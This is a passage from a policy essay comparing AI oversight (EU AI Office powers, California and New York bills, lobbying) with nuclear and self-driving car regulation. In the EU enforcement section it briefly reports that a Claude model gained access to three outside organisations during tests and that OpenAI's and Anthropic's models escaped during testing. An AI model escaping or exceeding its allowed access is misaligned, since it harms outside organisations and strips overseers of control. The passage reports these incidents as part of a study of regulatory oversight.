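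SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies this size. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, a maximum of at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

Under these rules, the state can punish a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it. But someone has to notice the violation, and without an auditor that will usually be the victim of an attack or an employee willing to risk their career. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's definition of a critical incident.

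### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger tools. It has been able to use them against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how they escalate:

1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, if the documents are not enough or its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access, including to source code.
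3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can avoid a ruling by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Article 92 comes closest to what the economists did in Gujarat, because the regulator chooses the outsider and the developer has to let them in. None of the American bills went that far. The Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Experts who do not rely on a developer for their next invitation would avoid much of the pressure that METR and Apollo face. But Article 92 lets the Office investigate without requiring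 it to check every model, so the Office may rarely use this power.

### Who works there

The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only a minority supervise frontier models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, Politis reports in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

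Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pay and job security may matter as much as the number of staff. A recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026) offers specialists a one-year contract, extendable to six years in total. Specialists who know that they must leave within six years, and that most of the other good jobs are at developers, have a reason to stay on friendly terms with those developers.

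### Enforcement so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its powers. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk. Mätzler, whose company represents developers in Europe, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had until then been very cooperative.

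The EU AI Office also asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a Claude model that had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

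By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, the EU's strongest powers will apply only when a model is close to release, a gap that OpenAI's safety committee may also have.

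Even before this, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively, but the Commission calls technical dialogue with developers "a first tool of choice". Dialogue is quicker than litigation, and a small office will learn a lot from it. It is also how regulators come to adopt the industry's view of a problem, so the Office would do well to publish what each dialogue changed.

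### Delays to the AI Act

An amending package, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the EU law. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay did not affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

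Christoph says the Commission's original proposal made the delay depend on whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready. National governments are also behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact for enforcing the Act.

### Lobbying, elections and federal pre-emption

Developers can afford to take part in every stage of lawmaking. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. That is not much by the standards of large industries, and election spending has since been much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment company Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's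 president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The company's chief executive proposed in November that federal law should require outside testing. Safety advocates will find Anthropic's side easier to like, but voters should be as wary of Anthropic as of any other company that helps to elect its future regulators.

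Much of this money concerns pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

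An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit gives states a reason to keep their laws modest and similar to one another. MultiState thinks the narrower scope of New York's final act may help it survive a legal challenge. Companies would benefit most from a weak federal law that blocked stronger state ones. Pre-emption could also help safety if Congress replaced the state laws with a serious national audit. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

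### Influence that informs and influence that weakens

The best-known study of regulatory capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. The experts mostly worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten influence over academics. These are expert opinions from before the SB 1047 veto, so they show where to look for capture but not how often it happens.

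In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that model developers got dedicated workshops with the people drafting the EU Code, while other participants had less access. Such privileged access is a warning sign, but the final Code kept outside evaluation anyway. The text still has to be checked for what the access achieved.

Regulators need to hear from developers, who know things about training and security that few officials do. Developers help regulators write a better-informed rule when they give reasons that others can check and the change they request would make sense even if it didn't benefit them. They weaken the rule when they gain from a change that gives the public nothing in return. The exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator passes this test, because anyone can check how many evaluators there are.

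Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is harder to classify. It published its objections, and it is sensible to worry about rigid guidance in an early field. But removing the Division also eliminated the body that would have accredited auditors. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the company's remaining concern about the weaker version, that the auditing rules still allowed "pre-harm enforcement", meaning enforcement before anyone has been hurt. Audits conducted only after harm would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so on this point the company was asking for too much.

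Nobody has shown that a developer got the audit requirements removed from SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Developers benefit from the removal, but that alone does not prove regulatory capture. Lawmakers could make these cases much easier to judge by publishing who asked for each late amendment and why.

### The case against compulsory audits

There are also good reasons to leave audits out. Auditors need a standard to check against, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist human control. SB 1047 required auditors to follow "best practices" that mostly did not exist yet. A legislator could reasonably fear that the law would lock auditors into the methods of 2024, or that they would check paperwork because it is easy to check.

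Qualified people are scarce too. If every frontier developer needed an audit in the same year, the few capable evaluators would have to give each audit less time or leave some of the work to firms that had never tested a frontier model. California lawmakers considered a partial remedy in AB 1405, a 2025 bill that would have screened auditors but not trained them. It would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing any audit that state law required. It would also have barred them from having any financial interest in the company they audited beyond their fee, according to the California Legislature.

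The objection about small companies is weaker than it sounds. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which would have added at most 0.6 per cent to the computing bill for the cheapest model covered by SB 1047. A start-up that could not afford the audit would not have been training such a model. The danger is that lawmakers later lower the threshold without reducing the audit requirements.

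How much an audit delays a model's release depends on how the law uses the audit. The June 2024 draft would have kept a useful model off the market until an auditor signed the certificate, and an auditor who feared blame for a disaster would have had little reason to hurry. The final bill required a yearly audit that did not hold up individual releases, which is a much better tradeoff if most models turn out to be safe.

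The most serious objection to requiring audits is that they can give false assurance. In Gujarat, compulsory audits produced years of reassuring numbers that were often invented. Without them, the regulator would at least have known that it lacked the facts. A careless AI audit could also be worse than none if it led officials to stop looking for problems.

But the Gujarat reforms also prevented most of the false reports. A law could apply similar rules to the few largest developers first, begin with claims that are easy to verify, and add harder ones as the science improves. The AI Office could try this under Article 92 without waiting for a new law.

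## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: from one-sided caution to lost independence

The EU's AI Office got its powers over frontier developers in August 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had stronger powers over American nuclear plants since 1975. Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without its licence, and it can order a plant to shut down. Critics complained for decades that it gave too little weight to the benefits of nuclear power. Congress tried to correct this in 2024 and President Trump in 2025, but Trump's changes have also taken away much of the NRC's independence.

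### A mission confined to safety

Congress created the NRC by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Combining those roles invited regulatory capture, so Congress made the NRC the regulator and moved promotion to another agency. Five commissioners lead the NRC, and no more than three may come from the same party. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

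The NRC's narrow mission made capture less likely but encouraged tunnel vision. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes the old statement of purpose, which was to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", promote national security and protect the environment. The statement didn't mention the electricity that reactors produce.

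The NRC's fees added to the problem. Nearly all its budget comes from the companies it regulates, and it bills applicants by the hour, recently at about $300. An applicant can't hire a more lenient regulator, so these fees don't corrupt the NRC the way fees corrupted Gujarat's auditors. But when NRC staff ask another question, the applicant pays for the time the staff spend on the answer, so the NRC has little financial reason to stop asking.

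### When a dose is low enough

The NRC bases its radiation rules on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. Scientists can detect the added risk at high doses but mostly can't at very low doses, because about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway and a few extra cases are hard to pick out.

If every dose does some harm, staying under a legal limit is not enough. The NRC therefore also requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA. The annual limit is 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, the latter being about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray.

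The difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) gives the NRC's example of a sensible threshold, $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one person-rem is one person receiving one rem). Standard estimates put the risk of a fatal cancer at 5 or 6 in 10,000 per rem, so the threshold values a life at roughly $9 million to $10 million. If extra shielding would spare ten workers 0.03 rem each, or 0.3 person-rem in total, it is worth buying if it costs less than $1,560.

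In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and seemed to admit that it had focused too narrowly on reducing doses. It wrote that people had often applied its standards "without a reasonable stopping point". Plants vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and the amount is generally well above the NRC's own figure. The NRC also thought that ALARA, by holding back nuclear power, might do society more harm than the radiation it prevents.

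Too much caution can also hurt the workers it is supposed to protect. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, described workers who wear full protective suits and respirators because of ALARA. The equipment slows them down, and the heat may harm them more than a small dose of radiation would (McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

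The NRC's admission should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the agency made it after the president had told it to reconsider the rule. As recently as 2021, it had refused petitions to drop both the model and ALARA, explaining that plants only needed to take reasonable measures. Second, the NRC expects the new rules to save the industry only about $9.53 million a year, or about $100,000 for each of the country's roughly 94 reactors. The estimate leaves out savings that the NRC couldn't quantify, and may miss what ALARA added to the cost of reactors that nobody built. Still, it seems unlikely that this rule did much to stop the United States from building reactors.

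### Deaths from the fuel burned instead

The most quoted estimate of how many lives nuclear power has saved comes from two climate scientists, Kharecha and Hansen. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), they calculated that the world's reactors had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009, mostly by reducing air pollution. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have generated the reactors' electricity, with coal supplying about 95 per cent of it. They multiplied the electricity from each fuel by the number of deaths that fuel causes per terawatt-hour (TWh), then subtracted the 4,900 deaths they attributed to nuclear power.

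Sovacool and other critics disputed the estimate. In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied having assumed that only nuclear power could replace fossil fuels. Their figures for deaths from coal and gas could be about four times too high or too low, but nuclear power would still be far safer than coal anywhere in that range.

The estimate covers reactors that ran, but the charge against the NRC concerns reactors that were never built. The same figures can give a rough idea of the losses from those unbuilt reactors. A large reactor produces about 7 TWh a year. The table is based on two illustrative assumptions, that 100 reactors went unbuilt and that the regulator was to blame for a fifth of them.

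| Fuel burned instead | Deaths per TWh | Extra deaths a year per missing reactor | For 100 reactors | A fifth of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 200 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Gas | 2.82 | 19 | 1,900 | 380 |

So the result depends on which fuel the country burned instead and on how far the NRC was responsible. Coal is the better assumption for the 1980s, and gas for roughly the past twenty years. The death rates also come from European data, and modern American plants may be cleaner. But even the lowest estimate in the table is 380 deaths a year, which a safety agency should take into account.

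### Why American utilities stopped building

In his May 2025 executive order, Trump blamed the NRC for most of the decline. According to Fetaverse's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a summary of the order, the country authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two new ones have entered commercial operation under the NRC since. The comparison is a little unfair, because dozens of reactors that already had permits started up in the 1980s. But the NRC did not approve construction of any new power reactors between 1979 and 2011.

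Hardly any utilities were asking the NRC to approve new reactors. The agency opened in 1975, and American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed the plants. High interest rates then made slow projects ruinously expensive.

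The NRC slowed the construction of some plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, it ordered changes to plants already under construction, and builders had to redo finished work while interest accumulated on their loans. Some of those changes were necessary because the accident had exposed real weaknesses. It is hard to separate the cost of regulation from the cost of construction in those years.

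In 2012 the NRC approved two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia after about four years of review. Construction took more than ten years and cost over $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. The NRC also licensed two reactors in South Carolina, which their owners abandoned in 2017 after spending around $9 billion. Several other utilities got licences but never started building, largely because natural gas had become cheap.

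The NRC's defenders can fairly say that it approved reactors nobody wanted to pay for. Its critics can reply that licences for large conventional reactors show little about new designs. A start-up deterred by the likely fees would never appear in the NRC's records. Regulation was probably a cause of nuclear power's decline but not the main one, so it is a mistake to blame the NRC for all the deaths from fossil fuels that nuclear power might have prevented.

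### What Congress asked for in 2024

Congress made a modest correction with the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan law that President Biden signed on 9 July 2024. According to a paper by the NRC lawyers Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, the act gave the agency a year to add efficiency to its mission statement, along with a requirement that regulation not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act also roughly halved the hourly fee for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

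This is a good way to correct a monitor that considers only one kind of risk. The NRC still has to protect the public, but it now has a legal reason to consider the downsides of delay. The word "unnecessarily" leaves it free to refuse a dangerous reactor. Christopher Hanson, the Democrat who chaired the NRC at the time, pointed out in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had also said the change would not affect the agency's historic independence.

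### The 2025 order and its deadlines

The administration's case for going further starts from the same complaint. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety against nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security. The government wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, partly because AI data centres need so much electricity. It would fall far short of that target if each new design spent years in review.

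The White House order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, therefore told the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and set deadlines for its decisions. The NRC gets at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can recover.

The cap corrects the incentive to keep asking questions, since the NRC will eventually have to pay for them itself. But it could push the NRC to approve a reactor too early. Suppose an engineer finds a problem with an emergency cooling system in the seventeenth month. The agency can refuse the licence and face an angry applicant and president, or approve it and hope the problem is minor. A deadline works best if the agency has enough staff to meet it, but the same order told the NRC to cut staff, according to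 Oklahoma's summary, *Executive Order 14300*. Press reports said nearly 200 people had left by late summer 2025, from a staff of fewer than 3,000.

### The dismissal and the Supreme Court

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after the order, the White House dismissed Hanson, who was by then an ordinary commissioner with four years left in his term. He said the president had removed him illegally and without cause. The White House answered that Trump had the right to remove people who exercise executive power on his behalf.

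A year later the Supreme Court largely agreed with the White House. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats the ruling as covering the NRC too. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court decided only the FTC's case, but describes similar protections against dismissal at other agencies as now legally precarious.

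The majority made a respectable argument that officials who make and enforce binding rules are using the president's power, so they should answer to the president, whom voters can replace. Someone who thinks the NRC spent fifty years ignoring the benefits of the industry it regulates may well want an elected politician to be able to intervene.

Former heads of the NRC mostly see it differently. Gregory Jaczko, who chaired it under President Obama, warned that the 2025 order would wreck the country's nuclear safety system. Allison Macfarlane, his successor, has argued that political control is a safety risk, and points to Japan, where the regulator was too close to the industry before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Both were defending an institution they once ran, but they also know how much pressure a chair faces over an unwelcome decision, and a commissioner who can be fired by email has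 a strong reason to give in to it.

The White House can also change the NRC's rules before they are published. A presidential order of February 2025 extended White House review to independent agencies, and the NRC lists this review among the requirements for its radiation proposal. Zhang reports that the NRC had planned to publish that proposal on 30 April 2026 but postponed it several times, until July. The delays don't show that anyone in the White House changed the text.

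### Keeping the science and dropping the rule

The radiation proposal is the best available test of the NRC's independence, and it shows that the agency has kept some. The order claimed that the linear no-threshold model lacked a sound scientific basis, and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC considered them but declined to adopt them, because it found no scientific consensus that a safe threshold exists. It cited an analysis which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem that workers may receive each year.

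But the NRC gave the president what he wanted on ALARA. Its proposed rule would replace the duty to keep reducing doses with requirements that apply at set dose levels. Workers likely to get more than 0.1 rem in a year would need training, and employers would have to monitor the doses of those likely to get more than 0.5 rem. Employers could also let some workers exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed low enough. The NRC cites global competition in AI as one reason for the urgency.

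In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the NRC of giving in to political pressure. The group's Edwin Lyman, who works on nuclear safety, told McDermott that the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle already allows people to weigh costs and that the NRC should improve it. Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to clarify what "reasonable" means and keep the principle.

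Huff's version seems better. The NRC could have made its $5,200 figure a binding limit, so that no inspector could demand more, while still requiring plants to take cheap precautions. The NRC says a clarification would not have lasted because habits of excessive caution were too strong. That may be true, but the NRC had not tried a binding limit first.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the agency is "just removing the ambiguity" and that the dose limits are not changing. The industry also has reason to keep doses low, since work in more radioactive areas is slower and more expensive. However, the NRC proposed raising a separate standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. When Senator Patty Murray asked for a longer public comment period, Nieh (2026) replied that 45 days was enough.

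### The rewritten rules by November 2026

The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for finishing the rules. In March the NRC said it was on target, with 21 proposed rules due by July and six more final rules in preparation, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Power Magazine reported that Nieh later conceded some rules would be late because of processing comments and an extra layer of review. The NRC was moving staff from lower-priority work and using AI to sort the comments.

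| Rule | Main change | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Test reactors | Applicants may use data from reactors tested by the Energy and War departments | Final, 22 October |
| Contested hearings | Hearings start before the technical review ends; most should finish in about a year | Final, 30 October |
| Outside safety committee | The committee concentrates on new designs and significant safety issues | Direct final rule announced 12 November |
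| Radiation | ALARA gives way to fixed steps | Proposed in July; the NRC refused to extend the comment period |

The change to hearings looks like a clear improvement. Hearings used to take years, partly because they waited for NRC staff to finish their technical review. Under the new rule, opponents can still object and applicants must meet the same safety standards (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

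The rule on test reactors also saves work, but it brings promotion and regulation closer again. The Energy Department, which wants more reactors and dropped ALARA from its own rules without a public process, will now have its test results used to support applications to the NRC. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one, and that the NRC will still judge safety for itself. To do that, the NRC needs enough experts to question what it receives.

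The third change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress created to advise the commission. In March the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a planned rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". By November the NRC was describing its plan as a way to focus the committee on the issues where it adds the most value. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the plan in a press release that Newsroom America published as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Sparing the experts from routine reviews makes sense, but only if the committee can still take up a case that the NRC considers routine.

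### Resident inspectors

The NRC also has resident inspectors who work inside the plants. Bak-Coleman thinks the plan for embedded evaluators at AI companies borrows from this arrangement. The comparison is useful because the inspectors' position is much stronger than the evaluators'.

Each operating plant normally has at least two resident inspectors. They are federal employees, and the NRC decides where they work. The plants' fees ultimately pay for them, but a plant can't choose its inspector or withhold the money because of a bad report. This arrangement is similar to the central pool that worked in Gujarat.

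Federal regulations require a plant to give its resident inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of a regular employee, subject to the same security and radiation checks. The plant may not warn staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to. No comparable law protects the access of METR's team at Anthropic.

The NRC also tries to stop inspectors from becoming too friendly with plant staff. It generally moves them to another site after seven years at most. Inspectors, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in the nuclear companies on an NRC list. AI evaluators could adopt the ban on shares immediately, but rotation would be harder because there are few frontier developers.

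### Davis-Besse

Despite these advantages, resident inspectors missed one of the most serious problems at an American reactor since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly, and its emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

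There were warning signs for years, as boric acid and rust kept clogging filters and air coolers inside the building that houses the reactor. The inspectors had access to the building and knew about some of this, but they didn't suspect that the rust was coming from the reactor itself, partly because they had little training in this kind of corrosion and partly because the NRC thought of Davis-Besse as a well-run plant.

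The NRC's headquarters then made things worse by letting Davis-Besse run past an inspection deadline. In 2001 it had asked plants with similar nozzles to check them for cracks by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency settled for a shutdown in mid-February. Its inspector general later found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision.

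The NRC did not care only about safety. It made newcomers pay for every extra question, yet it gave an established company extra weeks to run a damaged reactor. It was reasonable to consider the cost of closing a plant, as the agency's critics had always wanted, but the NRC should have compared the cost to the public of a few weeks without the plant's electricity with the risk of an accident. Instead, it gave too much weight to the company's losses and relied on the company for much of its information about the risk.

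Some of that information was false. FirstEnergy paid the NRC a fine of more than $5 million, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution after admitting that employees had misled the agency about the plant's condition. Nuclear operators have a strong reason to tell inspectors the truth because they can be prosecuted for misleading them, whereas an AI developer that misled its embedded evaluators might only have broken a contract.

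## Self-driving cars: what regulators were not told, and what bans cost

In 2024 the self-driving car company Cruise admitted misleading a federal safety agency, as the nuclear operator FirstEnergy had before it. Cruise and its rival Waymo both ran driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in San Francisco, under regulators that could order recalls or take away a permit. Cruise lost its permit three weeks after a crash, and its owner, General Motors (GM), later closed the business. Waymo kept growing, and by 2026 several cities were deciding whether to keep it out.

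### The crash and the briefings

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarised the crash for the agency on a video call the next morning and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing.

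That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for details of what happened after the crash. The company sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Ten days after the crash, Cruise filed another report that still left out the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong, and says the lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some employees knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues briefing officials. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials. Gizmodo quotes the lawyers' report as saying that Cruise's employees "remained silent" when the video froze. The company's leaders were more concerned with making sure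 reporters knew the robotaxi had not caused the original collision.

### How the omission came to light

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video. Cruise disputed this, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that the company had played the full video, or tried to, in its briefings. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

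InsideEVs reports that a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had received no video. In December the commission ordered Cruise to explain why it had left information out of its account.

The federal penalties came a year later. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors said they would drop the case if Cruise kept to a three-year agreement, which included a safety compliance programme and yearly reports. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December. The two fines were small for a company the size of GM, and losing the permit did far more damage.

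Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise's staff intended to deceive regulators in the briefings. This finding does not quite contradict the later admission, which concerned the written report. But Quinn Emanuel was no more independent than the law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Cruise and GM were both clients of Quinn Emanuel. The firm's lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's.

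### When the company supplies the evidence

Cruise owned the cameras, the driving logs and the software that had misread the crash. Officials had not seen the crash, and the person who was dragged was badly hurt, so officials relied on Cruise to tell them what had happened.

Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within a day, so access to the evidence was not enough. A busy official reads the summary first, and if it ends when the car stops, the official has no reason to keep watching the video. The DMV found out because another agency had information it lacked. A company that briefs several regulators separately can more easily leave each with a partial account, so regulators would benefit from routinely comparing what they are told.

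NHTSA's national database of self-driving crashes has a similar weakness, because the companies write the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the descriptions with the boxes companies had filled in on the same forms. At least 18 of 241 descriptions of crashes with an injury never mentioned the injury, and at least 20 of 112 left out an airbag that had gone off. Jang also had an AI model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the self-driving vehicle had struck the other, but the model recognised this in only 7. Jang thinks the companies' wording influenced the model.

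The companies had recorded the injuries and airbag deployments elsewhere on the form, so most of these omissions were not concealment. But they show how easily a reader can adopt the company's view of a crash. NHTSA could use random checks, as Gujarat did, and compare a sample of reports with the full video and the police record.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes far more about its safety than its competitors do. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's own researchers wrote it, using crash data from the reports Waymo must send to NHTSA and mileage from the company. They based the human benchmark on police-reported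 crashes and traffic data for the same places, types of road and types of vehicle.

Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes with injuries, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99. Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Crashes with suspected serious injuries fell by 85 per cent, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

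Waymo has since used the same methods on 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These are its rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo raised its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers because drivers do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and relatively dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make Waymo look better.

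### What outside researchers found

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and excluded crashes that they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. This removed 78 per cent of the crashes.

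They found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Its overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in what people report to the police may explain some of the gap. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

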